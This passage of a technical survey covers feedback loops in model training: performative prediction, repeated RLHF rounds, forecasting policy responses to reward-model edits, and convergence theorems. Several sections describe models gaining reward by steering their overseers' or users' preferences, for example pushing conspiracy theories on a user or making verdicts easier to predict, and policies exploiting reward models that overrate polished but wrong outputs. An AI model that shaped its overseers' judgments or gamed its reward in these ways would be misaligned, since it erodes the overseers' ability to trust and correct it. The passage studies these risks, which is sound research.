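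Wei and colleagues prove that, without any other training data, every single output can be an equilibrium of such a loop, a point where it stops changing. If the model produces only one picture of a cat, every pick is that picture, and the user's weights settle on its features. The same holds for any other output, so a loop with $n$ possible outputs has at least $n$ equilibria. If no other output has exactly the same features, a loop that starts close enough to the equilibrium, both in what the model produces and in what the user likes, ends up there. If two outputs share all their features, people cannot favour one over the other, so the loop does not return after a small shift between them.

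### What reference data change

*Reference data* are training data whose distribution does not depend on the current model, such as photographs or answers written by people who have not used the assistant. If a share $\eta$ of each round's training data consists of picks and the rest is reference data with distribution $p_{\text{ref}}$, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(y)=(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)+\eta\,p_t(y)\,H_t(y).$$

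In the example of the polished but wrong outputs, suppose that they make up 10% of the reference data and that people choose from many candidates. Their share then settles at a level that depends strongly on the mix:

| Share of picks in the training data | Long-run share of polished but wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12% |
| 80% | 26% |
| 90% | 54% |
| 100% | 100% |

While these outputs are rare, selection carries about $1.22\,\eta$ times their previous share into the next round. This factor is less than 1 when $\eta$ is below about 0.82, so the outputs would die out if the reference data did not keep supplying them. Above that threshold, they can spread without that supply. A little reference data therefore prevents a complete takeover, but the wrong outputs may still be the majority.

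A simple argument gives a firmer limit when people choose from few candidates. The selection factor can never exceed $K$, because an output cannot do better than win every time it appears. Suppose that no output is currently more than $M$ times as common as in the reference data. After the next round, none is more than $(1-\eta)+\eta KM$ times as common. If $\eta K<1$, this bound settles at

$$M=\frac{1-\eta}{1-\eta K}.$$

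If 10% of the data are picks from four candidates, no output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference data. Ferbach and colleagues prove the corresponding limit on KL divergence, $\log M$, for fixed tastes. The argument uses only the ceiling on $H_t$, so it also holds when tastes drift. It gives no guarantee once picks from four candidates make up a quarter or more of the data.

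Wei and colleagues prove something stronger for drifting tastes. If the share of picks is small enough, the loop has exactly one equilibrium and reaches it from any start. Their condition is

$$\eta\,\Big(2e^{2\gamma}\big(2+e^{2\gamma}\big)+4\gamma\,e^{4\gamma}\Big)<1.$$

The theorem's condition ensures that any two runs come closer together in every round, as measured by a combination of their outputs and their users' tastes. The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, since it rests on worst-case bounds at each step. At $\gamma=1$, it requires more than 99.7% reference data. At $\gamma=5$, the value in the main experiments, it allows fewer than one pick in ten billion training examples. The theorem therefore shows that enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point, but it gives little indication of how much is enough in practice.

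Reference data also don't correct bad choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) tested choices that an attacker had manipulated to mislead the generator. Adding real pictures moved the outputs back toward the real distribution, but a limited amount was not enough to defend against the attack.

### Experiments on images and text

In their main test, Wei and colleagues had an image generator produce 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures per round. A simulated user picked 5,000 of them, and the generator trained on these for 1,000 steps, with real pictures mixed in for some runs. Without real pictures, when the user started with a preference for aeroplanes, their share of the generator's output rose from about 10% to more than 95% within 20 rounds. When the user started with a preference for cats, the same model shifted towards cats. When half of the training data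 were real, the share of aeroplanes levelled off at about 50%. With 90% real data, all ten classes stayed close to equal shares, whichever preference the user started with.

The text experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and news items on four topics. When the user initially preferred sports, the share of sports items exceeded 90% after ten rounds. Science and technology items came to dominate in a similar way when the user initially preferred that topic. But GPT-2 did not reproduce the topic mix of its training data well. Even when it trained only on reference data with equal shares of each topic, its outputs were uneven, and the shares fluctuated from round to round.

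In these runs, selection changed the models' outputs much more than taste drift did. The main experiments used $\beta=0.01$, so about 82% of the user's original taste remained after 20 rounds. When Wei and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.3, aeroplanes took over more slowly, because the user first adapted to the even mix of pictures on offer. The slow drift in taste also weakens the evidence for a single equilibrium. After 20 rounds with 90% real data, the two simulated users still had very different tastes, though their models' outputs looked alike. This shows that the real pictures outweighed the users' picks, but the runs were too short to test whether tastes would also converge.

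The share of aeroplanes also grew much more slowly in the experiments than the formula predicts. With $\gamma=5$ and many candidates, one round should raise it from 10% to about 94%, but the generator took many rounds. One likely reason is that a short training run moves a network only part of the way toward its data. Another is that the half of the 10,000 pictures kept for training can include many that are not aeroplanes. With $\gamma=1$, the formula predicts 94% after five rounds, but the classes remained nearly balanced for all 20 rounds. Small advantages compound if each version copies the picks faithfully, but these experiments do not show that an advantage as small as 0.2 would persist despite the errors of real training.

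Wei and colleagues also looked for the lowest-cost reference data that would keep chosen classes from disappearing. They assigned each class a cost and aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks above 8% each. A reference set made up almost entirely of those four classes achieved this with 67% picks. An even mix with 50% picks cost slightly less but left all four below the target. In the text experiment, the designed set brought world news to 14%, just short of the 15% target. Both designs require someone to choose in advance which outputs to protect. These studies also simulated all their users with formulas.

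### Forecasting how a policy responds to a new reward model

The fixed advantage of 0.2 per round is a simplification, since the reward for a feature can depend on what else the policy does. In *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy's current outputs predict its next movement.

They borrow terms from economics. The *price* of a feature, such as headings, is how much an answer's score falls on average when someone deletes the headings and changes nothing else. The *supply* is how many headings the policy produces. When a developer edits or replaces the reward model, one could estimate the new supply from the changes in prices, taking into account which features tend to occur together. Wang and colleagues propose a more direct forecast:

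$$\Delta s\;\approx\;\kappa\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big(f(x,y),\,\Delta r(x,y)\big)\big].$$

The forecast change in a feature is $\kappa\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, \Delta r)$, where $f$ is the amount of the feature in an answer, $\Delta r$ is the new reward model's score minus the old one's, and $\kappa$ depends on how long and how fast the policy trains. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a question, of 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03. The covariance is 2.5, so with $\kappa=40$ the forecast is that answers will get 100 tokens longer.

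For small changes, this is the selection update again. A feature spreads when outputs that have it gain more than other outputs for the same case. Shapira and colleagues' formula for confident answers has the same form but describes the end point of training. Evolutionary biologists call the version for small steps the Price equation, after George Price.

To test the two forecasts, Wang and colleagues trained reward models that differed from a control mainly in how much they rewarded headings, list markers, closing summaries and lists of links. They calculated every forecast before starting 54 training runs from six versions of a small policy. They excluded two of the eight altered reward models from the main analysis because answers grew so long that many hit the length limit. The covariance forecast predicted the same direction for all six starting versions in 20 cases, and it was right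 in all 20. It explained 82% of the variation in headings, list markers and length after 200 steps, compared with 50% for the forecast based on the reward for each feature.

Most of the difference between the two forecasts came from length, where the forecast based only on the reward for each formatting feature explained 7% and the covariance forecast explained 84%. A reward model that favored headings more also gave higher scores to the long answers that contained them, which the first forecast misses. The covariance forecast also worked when the team switched to reward models trained on more preference data, explaining 66% of the response with the coefficients from the first runs.

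These policies did not reach the optimum in the KL formula. The fitted $\kappa$ was between 41 and 49, while the optimum corresponds to $1/\tau=200$. A policy restarted from the base and trained for a similar time would therefore also fall well short of its theoretical share.

Wang and colleagues also forecast the gap between a policy's score and its quality, which they measured with two stronger reward models. After 20 to 30 steps, the forecast ranked the six altered reward models almost perfectly by their effect on this gap, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By step 200, the ranking had largely reversed, with a correlation of −0.77. An edit that looks harmless in a short trial can therefore turn out worse than other edits later in the same run. For the real upgrades, the early order held.

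A follow-up test offers a partial explanation. One edited reward model gave less reward for formatting, which gave the policy an incentive to use less of it. Wang and colleagues measured this incentive before training and again after 400 steps, using outputs from the policy trained on this model. With a KL penalty weight of 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. With a weight of 0.005, it had changed sign for all three starting versions, so the edited reward model now rewarded formatting more than the control did. Wang and colleagues do not know why, and they decided on this analysis after seeing the earlier results. Still, the result is a reason not to extrapolate too far from a curve like the one from 10% to 86%, because the advantage that starts a drift may grow, fade or reverse as the policy's other behaviour changes.

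### Drift by selection and incentives to change future data

None of the updates described so far require the model to anticipate the next round. Training might also reward a model for changing its future data, which would be more worrying.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) use the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for performative drift, which is drift that a model itself causes. An incentive to cause such a shift is *present* if the shift would improve performance. It is *hidden* if the learning algorithm would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited training, and *revealed* if it would.

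In the simplest test, a model predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best immediate prediction is zero for both. But if the model predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error each time but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error, so it reduces total error over time whenever that variance is larger than 0.25. Models given ordinary gradient training did not learn to do this, because that training adjusts them only to reduce the current error.

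The behaviour could change when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, which runs several copies of a model and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. A copy that happens to predict above 0.5 gets easier data in the following steps, so it does well in the comparison and is copied. Selecting copies by their results over a longer period was enough to reveal the incentive to make later data easier, even though neither the error measure nor any individual copy took future steps into account.

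Companies such as GitHub similarly choose among candidate models by testing them on live users. If a test ran long enough for each version to change its users' habits, the version that made its users easiest to satisfy could win. Krueger and colleagues' result makes this plausible, but they worked with toy problems and a simulated news recommender. To prevent this, they proposed rotating the copies through different environments so that none benefits from the changes it causes. This worked on the toy problems but failed in the recommender simulation.

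The incentive can also sit inside the reward itself. In Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories. At first he would rate this at −100. Once it has turned him into a believer, he rates each further instance at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, influencing him for $T$ steps earns

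$$-100+100\,(T-1)=100\,(T-2),$$

which is positive whenever $T$ exceeds 2. A system that optimises only the next rating would leave him alone, since its first step costs 100 points. The incentive thus depends on how far ahead the objective reaches. RLHF that scores each answer separately contains no such trade-off, while training on a user's satisfaction over weeks of conversation could.

Scoring everything by Bob's initial preferences doesn't solve the problem. If he already believes in conspiracy theories when the developer records his preferences, the system will keep showing them to him even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of defining what the system should optimise when preferences change. Each either permits influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing. They also note that the same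 numbers can describe welcome influence. Bob's pattern also fits a programmer who at first finds an assistant's tests a nuisance but after a month wouldn't work without them.

Shortening the horizon can remove the reward for influencing Bob, but selection continues. In the example that began at 10%, each version was trained only on the last round's picks, and the share of polished but wrong outputs still reached 86%. Krueger and colleagues point out that, in general, removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit it, and it may still occur incidentally. A developer who finds that overseers' tastes have shifted toward a model's habits therefore can't conclude that the model learned to shift them.

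## Where repeated retraining settles

When the coding assistant displayed its predicted chance of acceptance, retraining moved its parameter $\theta$ from 0.15 to 0.1875 and then to about 0.197, each time covering three-quarters of the remaining distance to 0.2. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way whenever the loss and the data meet certain conditions. Training on human verdicts probably does not meet them, and even if retraining does settle, the resulting model may be bad.

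### The conditions for convergence

Two of the conditions concern the loss. It must be *smooth*, which means that its slope with respect to $\theta$ changes by at most $L$ when the parameters or a data point move by one unit. It must also be *strongly convex*, which means that it curves upward like a bowl, with a slope that rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of $\theta$. The third condition limits the model's influence on the data. A distribution map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if

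$$W_1\big(D(\theta),D(\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|\quad\text{for all }\theta,\theta'.$$

$W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must move to turn one distribution into the other. With $\varepsilon=0.25$, changing the parameters by 0.1 moves the data by at most 0.025 on average.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/L$, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and retraining approaches it from any starting point:

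$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon L}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\|.$$

For the assistant's squared loss, $L$ and $\gamma$ are both 2, so the threshold is 1. The assistant's $\varepsilon$ is 0.25, because raising a prediction by 10 points raises acceptance by 2.5 points.

The proof compares two models, $\theta$ and $\theta'$, a distance $d$ apart. Let $G(\theta)$ be the model a company gets by fitting the data from $\theta$. The data from the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so at any parameter value the slopes of the two average losses differ by at most $L\varepsilon d$. At $G(\theta')$, the average loss on the data from $\theta'$ has a slope of zero, so the average loss on the data from $\theta$ has a slope of at most $L\varepsilon d$ there. The loss on the data from $\theta$ has its minimum at $G(\theta)$, and strong convexity makes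 its slope grow by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance from that minimum. The two new models are therefore at most $L\varepsilon d/\gamma$ apart. If $\varepsilon L/\gamma$ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together, and retraining converges to the same model from every starting point.

The same factor determines how long this takes. If the factor is 0.25, four rounds reduce the distance to the stable model more than a hundredfold. If it is 0.9, a hundredfold reduction takes 44 rounds, which is about nine days for a company that retrains every five hours and eleven years for one that releases a model every quarter.

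Retraining can fail to settle if any one condition does not hold. Suppose that programmers accept an edit without looking when the displayed chance of acceptance is below 50%, but examine it closely and reject it when the chance is 50% or more. A tiny change near 50% then reverses every verdict, so the map is not $\varepsilon$-sensitive for any $\varepsilon$. The model predicts 100%, then 0%, then 100%, and no stable model exists. Without strong convexity, even a very weak influence can cause such swings. If the loss is linear in $\theta$, the best fit lies at one end of the allowed range, and a slight change in the data can move it to the other.

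The theorem assumes that the company sees the whole data distribution. For finite logs, Perdomo and colleagues guarantee only that retraining gets close to the stable model, and only if $\varepsilon$ is below half the threshold. This guarantee requires a number of verdicts per round that grows exponentially with the number of features in the data. They also cover loops that take a single gradient step after each deployment, under a stricter limit on $\varepsilon$ (below 0.5 in the assistant's case).

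### Why training on human feedback may not qualify

Wolf and colleagues argue that RLHF generally violates the sensitivity condition, because policy training can turn a small change in the reward model into a large change in the data.

Suppose two outputs are equally common under the starting policy and the reward model scores the first 0.01 points higher. After the next fit, it scores the second 0.01 points higher. Under the KL formula with $\tau=0.1$, the first output's share falls from 52.5% to 47.5%. With $\tau=0.0001$, the penalty weight that Wolf and colleagues used in their experiments, its share falls from almost 100% to almost zero.

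In this example the policy changes continuously with the scores, at a rate of at most $1/(4\tau)$, so some finite $\varepsilon$ exists, though it may be far above the threshold. Actual training moves policies less than the formula predicts. Wang and colleagues' policies responded between a fifth and a quarter as strongly as the optimum would have. But a small change in a large network's parameters can change its scores considerably. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by letting the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters, but that doesn't help if the policy magnifies small differences between predictions.

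The Bradley-Terry loss is also not strongly convex. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so infinitely many reward functions fit the verdicts equally well and the loss is flat in that direction. The loss is also nearly flat where verdicts are almost certain, with its curvature in the score difference falling from 0.25 for a tie to about 0.007 for a lead of five points. Perdomo and colleagues suggest adding a quadratic penalty on the parameters, which makes any convex loss strongly convex, but the loss of a deep network is generally not convex.

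Wolf and colleagues conclude only that fast convergence is not guaranteed and that developers might get closer to it by adjusting the training. The theorem gives sufficient conditions, so a loop that violates them may still settle.

### A signal that does not depend on the model

Hardt drops the requirement that the model's influence be small. He assumes instead that part of what people reward does not depend on the model at all. Suppose that overseers rate edits on a scale centred on zero, and that the predicted rating $f_t(x)$ appears beside each edit $x$. The average rating is then

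$$\mathbb{E}[v\mid x]=\alpha f^*(x)+\beta f_t(x).$$

The function $f^*$ is the *stable signal*, the part of the ratings that would be the same under any model, and $\alpha>0$ is its strength. The feedback strength $\beta$ is how many points the average rating rises when the displayed prediction rises by one point.

The company fits the next predictor with squared loss plus a penalty $\delta f(x)^2$ on large predictions. If every kind of edit stays in the data, it can choose the prediction $a$ for each edit separately, whatever the mix. With $m$ as the edit's average rating, it minimises $(a-m)^2+\delta a^2$. The slope $2(a-m)+2\delta a$ is zero at $a=m/(1+\delta)$, so

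$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}.$$

Setting $f_{t+1}=f_t$ gives the fixed point

$$f_\delta=\frac{\alpha}{1+\delta-\beta}\,f^*.$$

Each round multiplies the distance to this point by $\beta/(1+\delta)$, so retraining converges from any starting point if and only if $|\beta|<1+\delta$. The company can therefore stabilise the loop, however strong the feedback, by choosing a large enough penalty.

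With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=1.5$, the displayed prediction has more effect on the ratings than the stable signal does. The table gives the predictions as multiples of $f^*$ for two starting models, one that predicts zero for everything and one that ranks the edits in exactly the wrong order:

| Round | $\delta=0$, start at 0 | $\delta=0$, start at −3 | $\delta=1$, start at 0 | $\delta=1$, start at −3 |
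|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −3.5 | 0.50 | −1.75 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −4.3 | 0.88 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 13.2 | −9.6 | 1.53 | 0.81 |
| 10 | 113 | −60 | 1.89 | 1.72 |
| Limit | none | none | 2 | 2 |

Without a penalty, the predictions keep growing indefinitely, and the starting model determines whether the best edits end up ranked first or last. On a real rating scale, the predictions would cluster at the two ends. With $\delta=1$, both starting models converge to $2f^*$, and the one that began with the wrong ranking corrects it by round five.

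The penalty makes the model's predictions half as large as they should be. When the model predicts $2f^*$, overseers give ratings of $f^*+1.5\times2f^*=4f^*$ on average. Hardt concludes that retraining recovers the ranking of the alternatives but not the absolute numbers. Even without a penalty, this loop has a stable model, at $-2f^*$. Overseers who see those predictions respond with $f^*-3f^*=-2f^*$, so their ratings match the predictions even though the predictions rank the best edits last. Retraining moves away from this point unless it starts exactly there, but the point's existence is a good reason not to treat stability as a sign of quality.

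Accept-or-reject verdicts follow the same unpenalised recursion if $f$ is the predicted log-odds of acceptance and the company uses logistic loss. When a company needs only a ranking, for example to decide which of several edits to display first, it can also drop the penalty and rescale the predictor to a fixed size after every fit. Hardt proves that the ranking then converges to that of the stable signal for any positive $\beta$, unless the first predictor points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. Strong feedback slows the convergence. With $\beta=9$ and $\alpha=1$, the gap, measured by the tangent of half the angle between predictor and signal, shrinks by at least a tenth per round.

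Hardt's predictor affects people directly, whereas in RLHF a policy stands between the reward model and the overseers. A similar recursion holds for RLHF in a simple case that he does not discuss. Suppose that the company restarts its policy from the base each round, and that training has so far raised the log-odds of polished but wrong outputs by $u_t$. Overseers give these outputs an advantage of $s$ points, plus $k$ points per unit of $u_t$ because they come to like what they often see. If the reward model learns this advantage exactly and training reaches the optimum, then

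$$u_{t+1}=\frac{s+k\,u_t}{\tau}.$$

The weight of the KL penalty now has the role of $1+\delta$, and the loop settles if $k<\tau$. With $s=0.02$ and $\tau=0.1$, polished outputs that start at 10% settle at 12% if exposure has no effect, at 14% if $k=0.05$, and at 45% if $k=0.09$. If $k$ is 0.1 or more, their share rises toward 100%. A company with a weak KL penalty therefore has less protection against overseers who adapt to its model.

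### Estimating the strength of the feedback

A company can estimate $\beta$ from three successive predictors. If $\beta$ and the stable signal stay the same, each change in the predictor is $\beta/(1+\delta)$ times the previous change. In the third numerical column of the table, where the start at zero comes before round 1, the predictor goes from 0 to 0.5 to 0.875. The changes are 0.5 and 0.375, their ratio is 0.75, and with $\delta=1$ this gives $\beta=1.5$. For predictors that cover many cases, write $\Delta_t=f_{t+1}-f_t$ for the change that one fit makes. Hardt's estimates are then

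$$\beta=(1+\delta)\,\frac{\langle\Delta_{t+1},\Delta_t\rangle}{\langle\Delta_t,\Delta_t\rangle},\qquad \alpha f^*=(1+\delta)\,f_{t+1}-\beta f_t.$$

The angle brackets mean the average product of the two quantities inside them, taken over a fixed set of cases. The last formula gives the stable signal after two fits, so the company does not have to wait for convergence.

The estimate is likely to be most reliable in the early rounds. By round ten, the changes in the example have shrunk to about 0.03, and random error in the verdicts could easily exceed them. The estimate also fails if the overseers change between fits. If they receive new guidelines in the second round, the predictor reflects both the guidelines and the feedback, and the ratio no longer isolates $\beta$.

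### When the stable signal includes a bias

The stable signal $f^*$ does not have to be anything good. Hardt's example is the quality of a video, but $f^*$ includes whatever overseers reward regardless of the model. Suppose their ratings reflect an edit's quality $q(x)$ plus a bias $b(x)$ that does not change with the model, such as a bonus for confident comments. Then $f^*=q+b$, and retraining converges to a multiple of $q+b$. This is an inference from the theorem, not a result that Hardt states.

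For example, suppose a correct edit with hesitant comments has a quality of 1 and no bias in its favour, while a wrong edit with confident comments has a quality of 0.3 and a bias of 1. Their stable signals are 1 and 1.3. With the values from the table, the predictions settle at 2 and 2.6, so the wrong edit ranks first even if the company started with a model that ranked the two correctly. If the bias were only 0.5, the wrong edit's signal would be 0.8 and the correct edit would stay ahead. A constant bias reverses a ranking only when it is larger than the difference in quality. The two-step estimate cannot detect this bias because the formula returns $\alpha(q+b)$ as a single quantity, and separating quality from bias requires gold labels.

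The ranking can also go wrong without any bias if overseers rely on the model more for some edits than for others. When $\beta$ varies from case to case, Hardt's fixed point becomes

$$f_\delta(x)=\frac{\alpha f^*(x)}{1+\delta-\beta(x)}.$$

Suppose a renaming has a stable signal of 1 and a rewrite has one of 0.8, with $\alpha=1$. Programmers can check a renaming at a glance, so its $\beta$ is 0.2, but they rely on the displayed prediction for rewrites, where $\beta$ is 1. With a penalty of $\delta=1$, the predictions settle at about 0.56 for the renaming and 0.8 for the rewrite, so the rewrite ranks higher despite its weaker stable signal. A larger penalty makes differences in $\beta$ matter less, and above $\delta=3.2$ the renaming ranks higher again. The predictions are then much smaller than the ratings, so errors from limited data could obscure the ranking.

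A bias can also take effect late. When a policy discovers a new kind of convincing wrong answer, as Wen and colleagues' policy did, it produces outputs that the earlier reward model never scored. Overseers may have been biased toward such answers all along, but the bias had no effect until the policy could write them.

### Whether to aim for the stable or the optimal model

Most of the literature treats the performatively optimal model as the better goal. Kehrenberg and colleagues say it is typically more desirable because it has the lowest possible risk, and *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for suboptimal stable policies. This preference makes sense if the loss measures what people ultimately care about. But if the loss measures how well a model predicts verdicts, minimising it favours models that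 make verdicts easier to predict.

In *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025) study this side effect for a single yes-or-no outcome. If a model predicts acceptance with probability $\hat p$ and programmers accept with probability $p$, its average squared loss is

$$(\hat p-p)^2+p\,(1-p).$$

The left term is the model's error, and the right term is the uncertainty in the verdicts, which is largest at $p=50\%$ and zero at 0% or 100%. Minimising performative risk means accepting some error if that reduces the uncertainty by more.

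Suppose that programmers would accept 60% of edits without seeing a prediction. Once they see one, their acceptance rate is a weighted average of the prediction and this 60%. The following figures come from Tsoy and colleagues' formulas:

| Weight on the prediction | Stable model: predicted and actual | Optimal model: predicted | Optimal model: actual | Loss, stable → optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
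| 0.3 | 60% | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.240 → 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 80% | 68% | 0.240 → 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 100% | 80% | 0.240 → 0.200 |

The stable model predicts 60% and leaves the acceptance rate unchanged. The optimal model overstates acceptance. In the last row it predicts that programmers will accept everything, because this raises acceptance to 80% and makes their verdicts much easier to predict. The edits are the same throughout. An overseer who approved every output would be useless but perfectly predictable, so a performatively optimal predictor gains from moving overseers in that direction.

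Tsoy and colleagues give an example in which such a shift is welcome. If patients respond to a drug partly because they expect it to work, an exaggerated forecast of its effect makes the drug more effective, though it also makes drugs harder to compare. Making overseers more likely to approve a wrong edit has no comparable benefit.

The case for stability is weaker when people react against predictions. If programmers became more suspicious of an edit when the model predicted they would accept it, ordinary retraining would shift their verdicts more than the optimal model would, although the retrained model's long-run predictions would still be accurate. Tsoy and colleagues also restrict their analysis to binary outcomes and linear responses. They expect the preference for predictable data to hold in many other settings, but have not tested this on people.

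The choice between a stable model and an optimal one matters little when the model has little influence on the data. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the two are at most $2K\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $K$ is the most the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. A company could also base its loss on something other than verdicts, such as whether accepted code still works a month later. A performatively optimal model might then steer programmers toward better decisions.

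### When overseers respond slowly

Overseers may take months to adjust to a new model, and by then the company may have replaced it. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) study retraining when each round's data depend on both the current model and the previous round's data. They look for a *stable pair*, a model and a data distribution where no other model fits the data better and the data stay the same while the model is in use.

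A retraining loop can become unstable when outcomes depend on earlier outcomes. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the previous outcome and $\theta$ the current prediction. Ordinary retraining sets each prediction equal to the previous outcome, so the next prediction is $1+2\varepsilon\theta$. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the predictions go from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and keep growing. If the outcome depended only on the prediction, as $1+0.6\,\theta$, they would settle at 2.5. Brown and colleagues guarantee convergence for smooth, strongly convex losses when $\varepsilon$ is below $1/(1+L/\gamma)$, which is always stricter than the original threshold of $\gamma/L$.

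Their $\varepsilon$ covers the influence of both the model and the past, so the guarantee excludes some harmless loops. Suppose the assistant's programmers move only a tenth of the way toward their eventual response in each round. The past then has a weight of 0.9, well above the limit of 0.5. Retraining still settles at $\theta=0.2$, but more slowly, covering about 54% of the distance in ten rounds.

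A company could also leave one model in place and retrain only once the data stop changing. Brown and colleagues prove that this *delayed* retraining converges too, though their general bound on the number of deployments it needs is higher. It can still need fewer training runs when groups react at different speeds, for instance when some overseers adapt to a new model at once and others only several releases later.

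### Policies that act over many steps

An assistant such as Composer reads files, edits them and reacts to what the user does next, so its policy affects which situations it faces later in the same task. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the theory to such policies. Deploying a policy can change both the reward for each action and the probability that an action leads from one situation, or *state*, to another. A policy is performatively stable if no other policy would earn more reward in the environment its deployment creates.

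Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. They subtract a quadratic penalty with weight $\lambda$ on these frequencies, and prove that retraining converges to a stable solution of the penalised problem if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\omega)^4}.$$

$S$ is the number of states, $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how strongly rewards and transitions respond to the policy, and a reward $n$ steps ahead counts $\omega^n$ times as much as an immediate one. As in Hardt's recursion, a strong enough penalty stabilises the loop, but with only ten states, $\omega=0.9$ and both sensitivities at 0.01, the penalty's strength $\lambda$ must be almost two million. If the reward per step is at most 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so the penalty would almost entirely determine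 the policy.

This is a worst-case bound, so weaker penalties may work in practice. The proof also requires a finite set of states and actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) extends the result to environments in which rewards and transitions are linear in a set of features. The extension needs a new proof because the penalised objective is no longer strongly concave. Neither result covers a large language model that writes code with a real user.

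A small example from Mandal and colleagues shows what an optimal policy might learn. A policy chooses between actions $a$ and $b$, taking $a$ a fraction $\theta$ of the time. The reward is $0.5-\varepsilon\theta$ for $a$ and $0.5+\varepsilon\theta$ for $b$. In a coding assistant, $a$ could be a clumsy edit and $b$ an ordinary one. The more often programmers see the clumsy edit, the more it annoys them and the better the ordinary edit looks by comparison. Retraining settles on $b$ alone, which gives an average reward of 0.5. The performatively optimal policy makes the clumsy edit a quarter of the time and averages $0.5+\varepsilon/8$.

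## Experiments with repeated rounds of human-feedback training

The convergence theorems don't cover large networks trained on verdicts, so only experiments can show whether repeated rounds bring a reward model closer to its overseers' judgments or just give the policy new errors to exploit. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds, using a language model in place of human overseers.

### Four rounds with a model as the overseer

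The starting policy had 410 million parameters and had learned to imitate example answers from AlpacaFarm, a collection of 52,000 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. In each round, the latest policy generated two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a *gold model*, a reward model with 7 billion parameters, picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then fitted a smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, to these choices and trained a policy on its scores for 6,000 steps. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds and one with four.

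The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001. Some policies reached a KL divergence of more than 200 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) from the starting policy. In an answer of 256 tokens, the longest allowed, 200 nats makes each token on average about 2.2 times as probable as it was under the starting policy. The penalty for 200 nats was only 0.02 points of score, so it did little to keep the policy away from outputs that the reward model overrated.

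In the first round, the gold model's scores rose and then collapsed, falling below zero beyond about 200 nats. In the fourth round, they stayed positive at the same distances, and the gap between the reward model's and the gold model's average scores was smaller. The gains shrank after the third round, and a small gap remained in every configuration.

### Which verdicts and reward models to keep

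After several rounds, a developer can train the next reward model on the latest verdicts, on all verdicts so far, or on a sample from every round. Wolf and colleagues tried all three, restarting the policy from the base model each time. Using all the verdicts worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Using a sample the size of one round's verdicts worked slightly better than using only the latest ones.

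By the fourth round, the reward model trained on all the verdicts had 4,000 of them, while the other two had 1,000 each. Its advantage may therefore come from having more data, and the near tie between the two smaller sets suggests that it mostly does. The experiment gives a good reason to keep old verdicts, but little reason to think they are worth more than an equal number of new ones.

A developer can also pool the reward models from different rounds instead of the verdicts. Wolf and colleagues averaged the models' scores, averaged their parameters, or took the lowest score. Suppose three reward models score an answer 2.5, 0.3 and 0.2, because only the first was trained without verdicts on a trick that the answer uses. The average is 1.0, which still rewards the trick, while the lowest score is 0.2. But if the lowest score is used, a single reward model that scores an answer unfairly low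 is enough to hold it down.

With the small reward models, averaging scores or parameters brought no clear gain over using only the latest model. With the larger ones, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both improved considerably, and by the fourth round they came close to the results of pooling all verdicts. Both methods require the developer to run every old reward model during policy training.

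### Where each policy starts

Wolf and colleagues compared restarting from the base with continuing from the last policy and with a compromise, in which the new starting point lies between the last policy's parameters before and after training:

$$\theta_k^{\text{start}}=(1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}}+\eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}.$$

With $\eta=1$ the next policy continues from the last one, and with $\eta=0.5$ it keeps half of the movement.

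Restarting from the base was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's policy overfitted to the reward model again in the second round and never recovered. Their average gold scores were no higher than zero in rounds three and four. Restarted policies improved every round when their reward models were also trained on a sample of data from all rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety. When a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, there are few differences for training to reinforce, even if the new reward model is better.

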